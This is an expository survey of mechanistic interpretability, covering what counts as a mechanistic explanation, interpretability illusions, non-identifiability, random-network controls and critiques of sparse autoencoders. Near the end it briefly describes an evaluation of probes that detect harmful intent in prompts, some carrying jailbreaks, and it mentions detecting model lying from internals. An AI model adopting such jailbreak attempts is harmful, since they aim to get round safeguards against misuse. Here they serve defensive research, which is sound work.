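# Mechanistic interpretability: what counts as an explanation, and the critiques and negative results

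## What the field tries to explain and what counts as a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, instead of an engineer choosing each one, by adjusting them gradually until the network does well on its examples. As a result, engineers know all the arithmetic that a language model performs but mostly cannot say why that arithmetic produces one answer rather than another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. It adds that the field's methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement. Much of the conceptual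 difficulty concerns what counts as a "mechanism" or an "explanation".

### The basic objects, in one example

A language model should rate "is" as a more likely next word than "are" after "The manager", and the reverse after "The managers". *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses this pair to explain the field's experiments, and the example is simple enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

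A transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. Each token has a running list, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers, each with several attention heads, move information from one token's stream to another's. The blocks between the attention layers work on each token separately, and their hidden units are called neurons. At the end, the network converts the last token's stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

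The network has to represent somewhere that the subject is singular. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, and grammatical number is a good candidate. Features can't simply be matched one to one with neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, with features sharing neurons. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a pattern across many neurons, and the directions are nearly perpendicular, so they interfere little with one another.

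The sparse autoencoder takes that hypothesis as its starting point. It is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f gives the strength of one unit, or latent. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x, but training holds all except a few of the f's at zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each latent will then match one feature, such as "plural subject". A linear probe goes after the same feature with the help of labels. The researcher collects activations from sentences with singular and plural subjects, marks which is which, and fits a simple classifier that tells them apart by a weighted sum.

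A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can ablate a component, which means removing its contribution or replacing it with an average. Activation patching is more targeted. Let y be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and suppose that y is −3 on "The manager". The researcher runs the model on "The managers" and stores the activation of one neuron or head, then runs it on "The manager" with that component's activation replaced by the stored value. If y rises to −1, the component has an indirect effect of 2. By repeating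 this across components and the connections between them, researchers assemble a circuit, a small part of the network that they credit with a particular behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property. Probes can check the first condition, ablation the second, and patching the third. For example, patching in the "plural" activation makes the model treat a singular subject as plural.

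### What the workshops asked for

The organisers of the field's July 2024 workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, invited criticism of these tools, including "rigorous negative results" and position pieces on questions such as "what is a feature?". They asked how to avoid "interpretability illusions", meaning explanations that look right but are spurious, and whether popular techniques suffered from unnoticed illusions. They also addressed the complaint that the field picks toy tasks, and asked for cases in which its methods win a "fair fight" against strong baselines (simpler or standard methods, such as further training on the task).

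The call for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS added an explicit test. Authors had to argue convincingly that their work advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". The 2024 organisers had described the field as reverse engineering networks into human-understandable mechanisms, but a paper can pass the 2025 test without finding a mechanism. In a follow-up notice, the 2025 organisers promised an "expansive view" of what counts. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third meeting at ICML 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended the 2025 workshop. They planned the third meeting's programme around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches, roughly over whether partial, useful knowledge of a network's internals is enough.

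### What "mechanistic" means

The looser wording of 2025 fits a longer drift in the word. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, separate four uses:

- The narrow technical use covers research that discovers causal mechanisms leading from input to output by way of the network's intermediate activations.
- The broad technical use covers any description of a model's internals, causal or otherwise.
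- The narrow cultural use covers whatever comes out of one community, which grew up around AI safety and the "circuits" essays that Chris Olah and colleagues began to publish in 2020.
- The broad cultural use covers all interpretability research, because older groups who studied language models have taken on the label as well.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and were then losing credibility. When the new community moved from images to language, it met people who had been probing and ablating language models for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe think it has since repeated several of their arguments. One was about baselines, because many probes that weren't carefully designed had seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Work labeled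 "mechanistic" does not necessarily make a causal claim.

Philosophers of science have a more settled account of mechanistic explanation. As Millière and Buckner present it, such an explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation by which the parts and their activities together produce the phenomenon. The stock example is explaining how a clock works by opening it and watching the gears. The account rests on an interventionist view of causes, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Patching and ablation are attempts to carry out such interventions.

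Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* explanations concern the network itself, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token. *System-level* explanations concern what surrounds the network, such as the prompts, the sampling of words, the tools and any other models involved, so reading the reasoning a chatbot writes before its answer is a system-level method. Model-level explanations are limited because the whole system acts in the world, and a group of interacting agents may do things that no study of one network would reveal.

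*Ontic* explanations refer to real entities. The claim that a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen, describes causal steps but isn't ontic, because the aether doesn't exist. *Epistemic* explanations, by contrast, are idealisations that help people predict and aren't meant to refer to real entities.

*Causal-mechanistic* explanations trace a continuous chain from cause to effect. This excludes correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, where neither causes the other. It also excludes purposes ("the heart is for pumping blood") and general laws that omit the underlying process, as "metals expand when heated" omits the vibrating atoms. In the agreement example, "the model writes 'is' because English verbs agree with their subjects" states a law without describing the mechanism.

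*Falsifiable* explanations make predictions that could fail. For example, if a direction encodes grammatical number, then shifting the activation along it should switch the verb between singular and plural in sentences that weren't used to find the direction.

### Does a network contain its own explanation?

The definition rests on a bolder claim from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that a network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour if it generalises, meaning that it does well on inputs it never saw in training. Training data reflect regularities in the world, and a network can succeed on new data only to the extent that it has learned some of them. Its computations over what it has learned are, in idealised form, what they call the "ur-explanation", which it is the researcher's job to extract.

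An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, a stronger condition, to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the network's own. For example, the rule "write 'are' after a word that ends in s" handles both "The manager" and "The managers" correctly, but it is explanatorily faithful only if the model works that way inside.

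A sceptic can accept that the network goes through definite steps, and that a false account of those steps is false however well it predicts, but still deny that the steps are an explanation. A clock's gears move its hands, but an explanation of the clock is something one person gives and another understands. On this view, the network contains a mechanism but no explanation.

One could also deny more substantial claims, such as that the steps are tidy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves allow that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics. Another claim one could deny is that there is a single underlying explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for uniqueness, and for the reality of what explanations refer to, by adapting the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least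 roughly true. This seems to support the idea that something in a successful network tracks the world. It gives much less reason to think that only one description of that something is correct, and the formal results on non-identifiability, where several explanations pass the same tests, challenge the claim of uniqueness.

Finally, a sceptic can deny that people could understand the explanation once they had it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model relies on but no human can grasp. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts are few or unimportant. They think the field can succeed only if some version of this principle is true, but they offer no argument that it is.

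### First hard case: the complete list of weights

A full list of a network's weights, together with the rules for applying them, predicts every output but explains nothing to a person. Yet it meets all four conditions: it concerns the model alone, the weights are real, the chain from input to output has no gaps, and one wrong output would refute it. It is also perfectly faithful in the explanatory sense, since it reproduces the activations at every layer. Millière and Buckner make the same point about a complete mathematical description of a language model, which they call useless as an explanation of what the network does in specific contexts.

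Ayonrinde and Jaburi's reply relies on ideas outside the four conditions. They say an explanation compresses what it explains in a way that helps someone understand it. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. The weights belong to the implementation, which is already known, while the field is trying to find the goal and the algorithm. The four conditions therefore determine what kind of explanation something is, but not whether it is good.

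Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that when explanations are judged partly by whether people understand them, the best explanation depends on the concepts a person starts from and what that person wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more detail than someone who wants to steer a model roughly in one direction.

### Second hard case: redundant causes

The other difficulty, which Mueller raises in a paper at the 2024 workshop, is that ablation studies can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. A test that counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it would therefore wrongly conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

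An invented case shows how. Suppose that two neurons, A and B, are each either off (0) or on (1), and that a later unit computes

h = 1 / (1 + e^−(8A + 8B − 4)).

The value of h is almost exactly 1 when both neurons are on, 0.98 when only one is on, and 0.02 when neither is. When both are on, ablating just A or just B lowers h by less than 0.02, but ablating them together removes nearly the whole response. Circuit studies usually keep only the components whose individual effect exceeds some threshold, so they would leave out both neurons.

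Researchers have found a related pattern, preemption, in language models. In the standard example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Similarly, "backup heads" are attention heads that take over when a researcher ablates the heads that normally perform a function. Mueller holds that ablating one component at a time will find the main component in such cases but miss the backup. Finding even the main component seems to require an imperfect backup, since a perfect one would leave the output unchanged and hide both.

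Testing every combination of components would solve the problem in principle, but the number of combinations doubles with each component added. Mueller suggests measures that take less computation: searching greedily over sets, using more varied data, and intervening in both directions (switching components on where they were off, as well as the reverse). Intervening in both directions works in the invented case, because turning on A alone when both neurons are off raises h from 0.02 to 0.98.

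It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Redundancy is common in trained networks, which people can often prune heavily without hurting performance much. But Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, the two-rocks case, in a large language model. The effects of causes that act together often add up, and then each cause has a measurable effect of its own. Networks may, however, encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would be systematic and the problem more serious than a few lost components.

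The case is a bigger problem for the usual test for a mechanism than for the definition of one. The interventionist definition requires only that *some* intervention on A changes the outcome while everything else is held fixed. A meets this requirement if we are allowed to fix B at "off". Mueller likewise concludes that counterfactual theories of causation are good enough for neural networks, provided researchers interpret the results correctly.

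If A causes B and B causes C, it doesn't follow that A causes C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, an early component in a network can shape a later one that matters and still have almost no effect on the output when a researcher ablates it. Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had traced how the model continues numbered lists, and its circuit included a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with no apparent causes. Mueller reran the same method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain that led from features for particular numbers to features for lists of numbers, and then to features for increasing lists. The original circuit lacked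 this chain because the earlier study counted only effects on the final output, so the circuit falls short if an explanation must be a causal chain without gaps.

### Choosing between explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and explained the same model with incompatible mechanisms, though both explanations looked valid. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of "explanatory virtues", properties they take to be signs of truth. They draw these virtues from several schools in the philosophy of science.

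Some are familiar. *Accuracy* is the probability that an explanation E gives to the data at hand, P(data | E), and *fruitfulness* is the same quantity for data that nobody had when the explanation was made. *Unification* rewards an explanation for connecting observations beyond what it predicts about each one separately. *Lawfulness* means appealing to general principles about networks. *Simplicity* comes in three versions (the number of entities, the length of the description, the length of the shortest program that generates it), and the versions can rank the same explanations differently. The most distinctive virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch: a good explanation is *hard to vary*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalise this as sitting at a local maximum of

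log Accuracy(E) − complexity(E),

so that no small edit makes the explanation better on balance.

Of the two hard cases, this formula should reject the list of weights. If one can delete many weights with little loss of accuracy, then a shorter description is almost as good, at least where small errors in the output are tolerable. The redundant neurons are harder to handle. Where A and B always fire together, a circuit containing only A predicts the outputs almost as well as one containing both, and it is shorter, so the formula may favour the incomplete circuit. Only further data can correct this, such as a run with A ablated in which the behaviour survives. The virtues help to rank explanations against the experiments that someone has run, but they cannot make up for a missing experiment. There is also no agreed way to weigh the virtues when one explanation is simpler and its rival more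 unifying.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the list to four of the field's methods and find that simplicity, unification and lawfulness are often neglected. They view compact proofs most favorably. In this approach, researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the model's performance and count a shorter proof as a sign of better understanding.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question an assumption they find in much of the field's writing, that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. For example, when a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several finer ones, researchers tend to treat the split as a defect. Biologists, by contrast, study mechanisms nested inside mechanisms, from ecosystems down to molecules, without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues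 would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

They also distinguish two meanings of "feature", which removes some of the confusion over the word. It can mean something inside the network, such as a direction, or a property of the input, such as plurality. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. Which contents a model represents is a separate question from whether its vehicles are single neurons or directions across many neurons, and evidence on one question need not settle the other. Research on deception also needs clear definitions. To detect lying from a model's internals, a researcher first has to say what lying is and whether the model has the states that lying requires.

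Their pluralism has a limit. A coarse and a fine description of the agreement circuit can both be right, just as accounts of an organ and of its cells can. But if two explanations assign incompatible algorithms to the same model at the same level, at most one can be right, even if they serve different purposes.

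## How a convincing explanation can be wrong

Two explanations that can't both be right sometimes both pass the field's standard tests. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that passes these tests but misdescribes what the network computes.

### The same neuron on different texts

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about what songs mean. On a set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. On novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these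 datasets would have found a clear explanation of the neuron, but that explanation would have depended on which dataset they had.

To test whether neuron 221 was unusual, they ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model. For each neuron in a random sample, they took the ten sentences that activated it most. They did the same for random directions in the activation space, and added sets of ten random sentences for comparison. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, 27 of the 33 for random directions and 4 of the 29 made of random sentences. Across the four datasets, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

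Random directions did as well as neurons at producing readable patterns, so a readable pattern is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences change with the dataset. The results also depended partly on how readily annotators reported patterns, with one reporting 1.6 per direction and another 0.56.

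Some directions in BERT seem to have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of word-neuron pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets. Chance would produce such a trend in about 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset, and almost never in all four. But ten top examples from one dataset aren't enough to identify these directions, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

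### Patching part of an activation

Top examples show only a correlation, whereas patching tests for an effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that patching can mislead as well when researchers replace only part of an activation. If features are directions, it is natural to replace just the part of the activation that lies along one direction. Let b be the activation in the current run, a the activation from the other input, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is then

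b + ((a − b) · v) v.

Suppose an activation is just two numbers, (x₁, x₂). The first encodes a concept as +1 or −1, but nothing later in the network uses it. The output equals x₂, which is 0 on every input. Patching from a = (1, 0) into b = (−1, 0) along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 adds to b the component of a − b along v. Since a − b is (2, 0), that component is √2, so the patched activation is b + √2v = (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. Patching the other way gives (0, −1). These effects make it look as if the diagonal encodes the concept and controls the output, even though the network never uses x₁.

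Makelov and colleagues call x₁ causally disconnected and x₂ dormant. The diagonal correlates with the concept only because of x₁, and affects the output only because of x₂. Patching either number alone doesn't change the output. Neither does patching both in full, which only turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0). It is a useful warning sign that patching part of the activation has an effect when patching all of it doesn't.

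They looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had traced a circuit for this task in which some attention heads signal the position of the repeated name and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. The block of neurons in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and had seemed to contribute little.

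Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on the layer 8 neurons and, for comparison, on the residual stream just after that layer. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The table gives the average share of the model's preference for the right name (the difference between the two names' logits) that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the average preference reversed.

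| What the patch replaced | Layer 8 neurons | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the neurons, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that never reaches the residual stream, and patching all the neurons at once slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the three patches had roughly the same effect. The pattern was clearer in the larger GPT2-XL, where patching along a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole block of neurons had a negligible effect.

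Makelov and colleagues also show that fact editing, in which researchers change a layer's weights to overwrite one fact, can work through a dormant direction. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the layer stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument uses a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the genuine carrier of the signal, but it fails their own test, which removes the disconnected part of a direction, the part that doesn't affect the output, and checks whether the effect survives. Raising the third number by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output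 unchanged, so the third number's direction has a disconnected part. Patching the third number from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 if the disconnected part is removed. Wu and colleagues conclude that such overlaps with disconnected directions are ordinary facts about the geometry of networks, because nothing forces activations to vary only in directions that later layers read.

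They also criticise the experiments. The patch on the layer 8 neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. A fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50% on the measure in the table without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component matters if patching it removes half the preference. The objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is harder to answer. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may have captured nothing more general than "give the other answer". The experiment with names avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names and templates.

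The reply shows that a network can use a direction even when a large part of that direction is disconnected. It doesn't justify the disputed inference from "patching along this direction changes the output" to "the network uses this direction". The toy counterexample also lacks the warning sign, since patching all three hidden numbers from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5. Another reading of the layer 8 result is that the neurons contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely, partly because they still found such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

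In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoid the argument about disconnected parts. Their version needs only one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, with no connection between the two in the network. They took Pythia 1B, a language model that handles verb agreement well, and searched for a feature by which the *gender* of the subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. No competent model of English follows that rule, but the search still found such a feature. Patching it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man pushed the model towards a plural verb.

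Sutter and colleagues' second example is more plausible. The hypothesis, which comes from a benchmark for the field, is that a model adding two-digit numbers represents whether to carry a one. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature that behaves this way, so that patching "no carry" into 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 81. Yet ablating the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that backup components might have hidden some of the damage. They also needed a slightly more flexible search than standard DAS, which had weaker effects on both tasks. They then searched for a feature that the model really should have, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, which determines the verb's form. In that case, the direction that separated the inputs lined up with the one that changed the output. Checking for this alignment is a practical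 way to catch a spurious feature.

### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the field's tests when a network is small enough to search almost completely. They trained tiny networks on logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify an algorithm made of simpler gates and the neurons that carry it out.

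They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they looked for subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, then for every way to assign logic gates to those subnetworks' neurons that fits the activations. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that perfectly match its intermediate steps under patching.

One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two algorithms on this network and found both, with 159 placements in total. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had only one circuit-based explanation,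 and fewer than 2% had only one placement of an algorithm.

This doesn't mean that a network contains 910,000 algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible when they differ only in which neurons carry out the algorithm, and the circuit-first search never intervenes on the intermediate steps to test them. But the stricter algorithm-first search didn't narrow the results to one explanation either, nor did preferring simpler explanations.

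It is unclear how far the problem extends to large models. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for models that use the same neurons for many things. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix its value uniquely. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability papers making causal claims should list the assumptions under which their evidence would single out one mechanism, as economists do. Researchers who use patching, for example, would have to state their assumption that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and explain what would follow if it did. Lin and Liu searched the text of ten prominent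 papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, though six papers discussed some of them. Eight at least partly substituted a score, such as faithfulness, for an argument that the score identifies the mechanism. The other two, including the paper by Makelov and colleagues, were critiques of methods.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder recorded a section dedicated to assumptions in any of them, and between 19 and 26 papers gave a score instead of stating their assumptions, depending on how one settles the coders' disagreements. This second audit is weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the body of a paper has a section on assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score, where 0 is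 chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The subspace illusion is a better argument for disclosure than these counts, because in that case an unstated assumption failed and changed the conclusion.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

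*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. In place of the salmon, it uses an untrained network with random weights, which has learned no mechanism for the task. In one demonstration, a randomly initialised BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe had some success predicting sentiment. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. The probe may have found real information, since random weights can preserve information about the words in a review, but that doesn't mean the network computes sentiment.

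The paper gathers similar results for saliency maps, circuit discovery and other methods. One is Heap and colleagues' (2025) finding that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable latents even on randomly initialised transformers. These latents presumably reflect structure in the text, since the transformer has learned nothing. A readable latent in a trained model could have the same origin, and its readability alone can't show whether it does.

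The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first declares which questions about the network the explanation should answer (such as "what would the output be if this head's activation were zero?"), which explanations are admissible, and how to measure error, D. The total error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

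The best explanation has the lowest error, L. If even the best has a high error, the researcher has been considering the wrong kind of explanation. If several tie for the lowest error, the task is not identifiable, and the researcher should report all of them. An experiment covers only a sample of questions and inputs, so the estimate of L needs a margin of error.

The researcher would then compare the finding with what the same method yields on randomised networks. This can take little compute, because a result stronger than those from all 20 randomised versions has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Randomising one block at a time gives a finer comparison than randomising the whole network. For circuits, the paper names *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) as the closest existing practice, because it adds formal hypothesis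 tests to criteria such as faithfulness.

Random controls would not have helped with the XOR networks, though, because those networks had learned the task and thousands of explanations still fitted them equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this abundance of equally good explanations as the deeper problem. In causal studies, it attributes the problem largely to redundant pathways that can each produce the behaviour.

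### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic entities but make identical predictions. A pragmatist can likewise accept several explanations of a network if each helps to predict or control it. Méloux and colleagues apply this view to the dispute over patching, suggesting that the directions DAS finds may be useful for control even where they misrepresent the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view, but adds that although researchers are free to choose their questions, which explanations best answer those questions is a matter of fact.

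A network could compute XOR as "at least one input is on, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two methods always give the same output, so either description is enough to predict it. But only the first method has a step that detects when both inputs are on, and disabling that step would make the network output 1 in that case. Anyone who plans to edit the network needs to know which method it uses, and trying the edit is one way to find out.

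Researchers can break ties between explanations by asking more questions of this kind, but not by dropping the awkward ones, which can only leave more explanations tied. When several explanations remain tied, researchers therefore can't claim to have found *the* algorithm, but they can still claim that an explanation is good for a stated purpose. That purpose has to stay within what the experiments covered, because explanations that make the same predictions for every input tested so far can still make different predictions for the next one.

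## Tests of sparse autoencoders and the return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders were meant to reduce the number of rival explanations by identifying the right units for explaining a network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and looked for better units in the latents of an autoencoder. Researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's "true features", so that each latent would be a concept the model uses in its computation.

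### What the training rewards

An autoencoder learns by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where x is an activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, S(f) is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Neither term refers to the model's concepts, and together they can favour the wrong ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents could learn exactly those features, and it would need two active latents for a blue square. One with nine latents could give each combination its own latent. Both reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, but the second needs only one active latent at a time, so the penalty favours it even though the network has no separate feature for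 blue squares.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). To test completeness, they inserted latents from larger autoencoders for GPT-2 Small into smaller ones. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already captured. Others improved it, so the smaller autoencoder was incomplete. In an autoencoder with 1,536 latents, 657 latents had no close counterpart in a 768-latent autoencoder, including one for the phrase "make sure".

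Researchers tested whether latents can be broken into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from a large sparse autoencoder. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

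Larger autoencoders fill gaps left by smaller ones, but they also seem to merge concepts, as in the blue square example, so there may be no right size. The evidence for merging is incomplete because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and Leask and colleagues didn't study the largest autoencoders.

Sparse autoencoders also fail to find a unique set of latents for a model. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents closely matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

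Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. The reconstruction scores alone therefore could not distinguish the designs. TopK recovered nearly everything when all features were equally common, so the failure isn't inevitable.

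### Google DeepMind's test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore looked for a practical task on which autoencoders might beat a standard method. The team chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The team expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to generalize better to new kinds of prompt than an ordinary linear probe.

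The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included one of four jailbreaks. Others had an added instruction that made them harmless, such as asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new instructions that made harmful requests harmless.

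The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dense linear probes, which use the whole activation, scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and did nearly perfectly on further prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on new kinds of prompts, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

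One possible reason was that the autoencoders had not been trained on the model's own chat responses. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probes. The team also trained dense probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. On familiar kinds of prompt, these probes scored less than 0.003 below probes trained on the original activations. Out of distribution, they scored 0.048 below, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned autoencoder. The autoencoders apparently discarded information that a probe needs to generalise.

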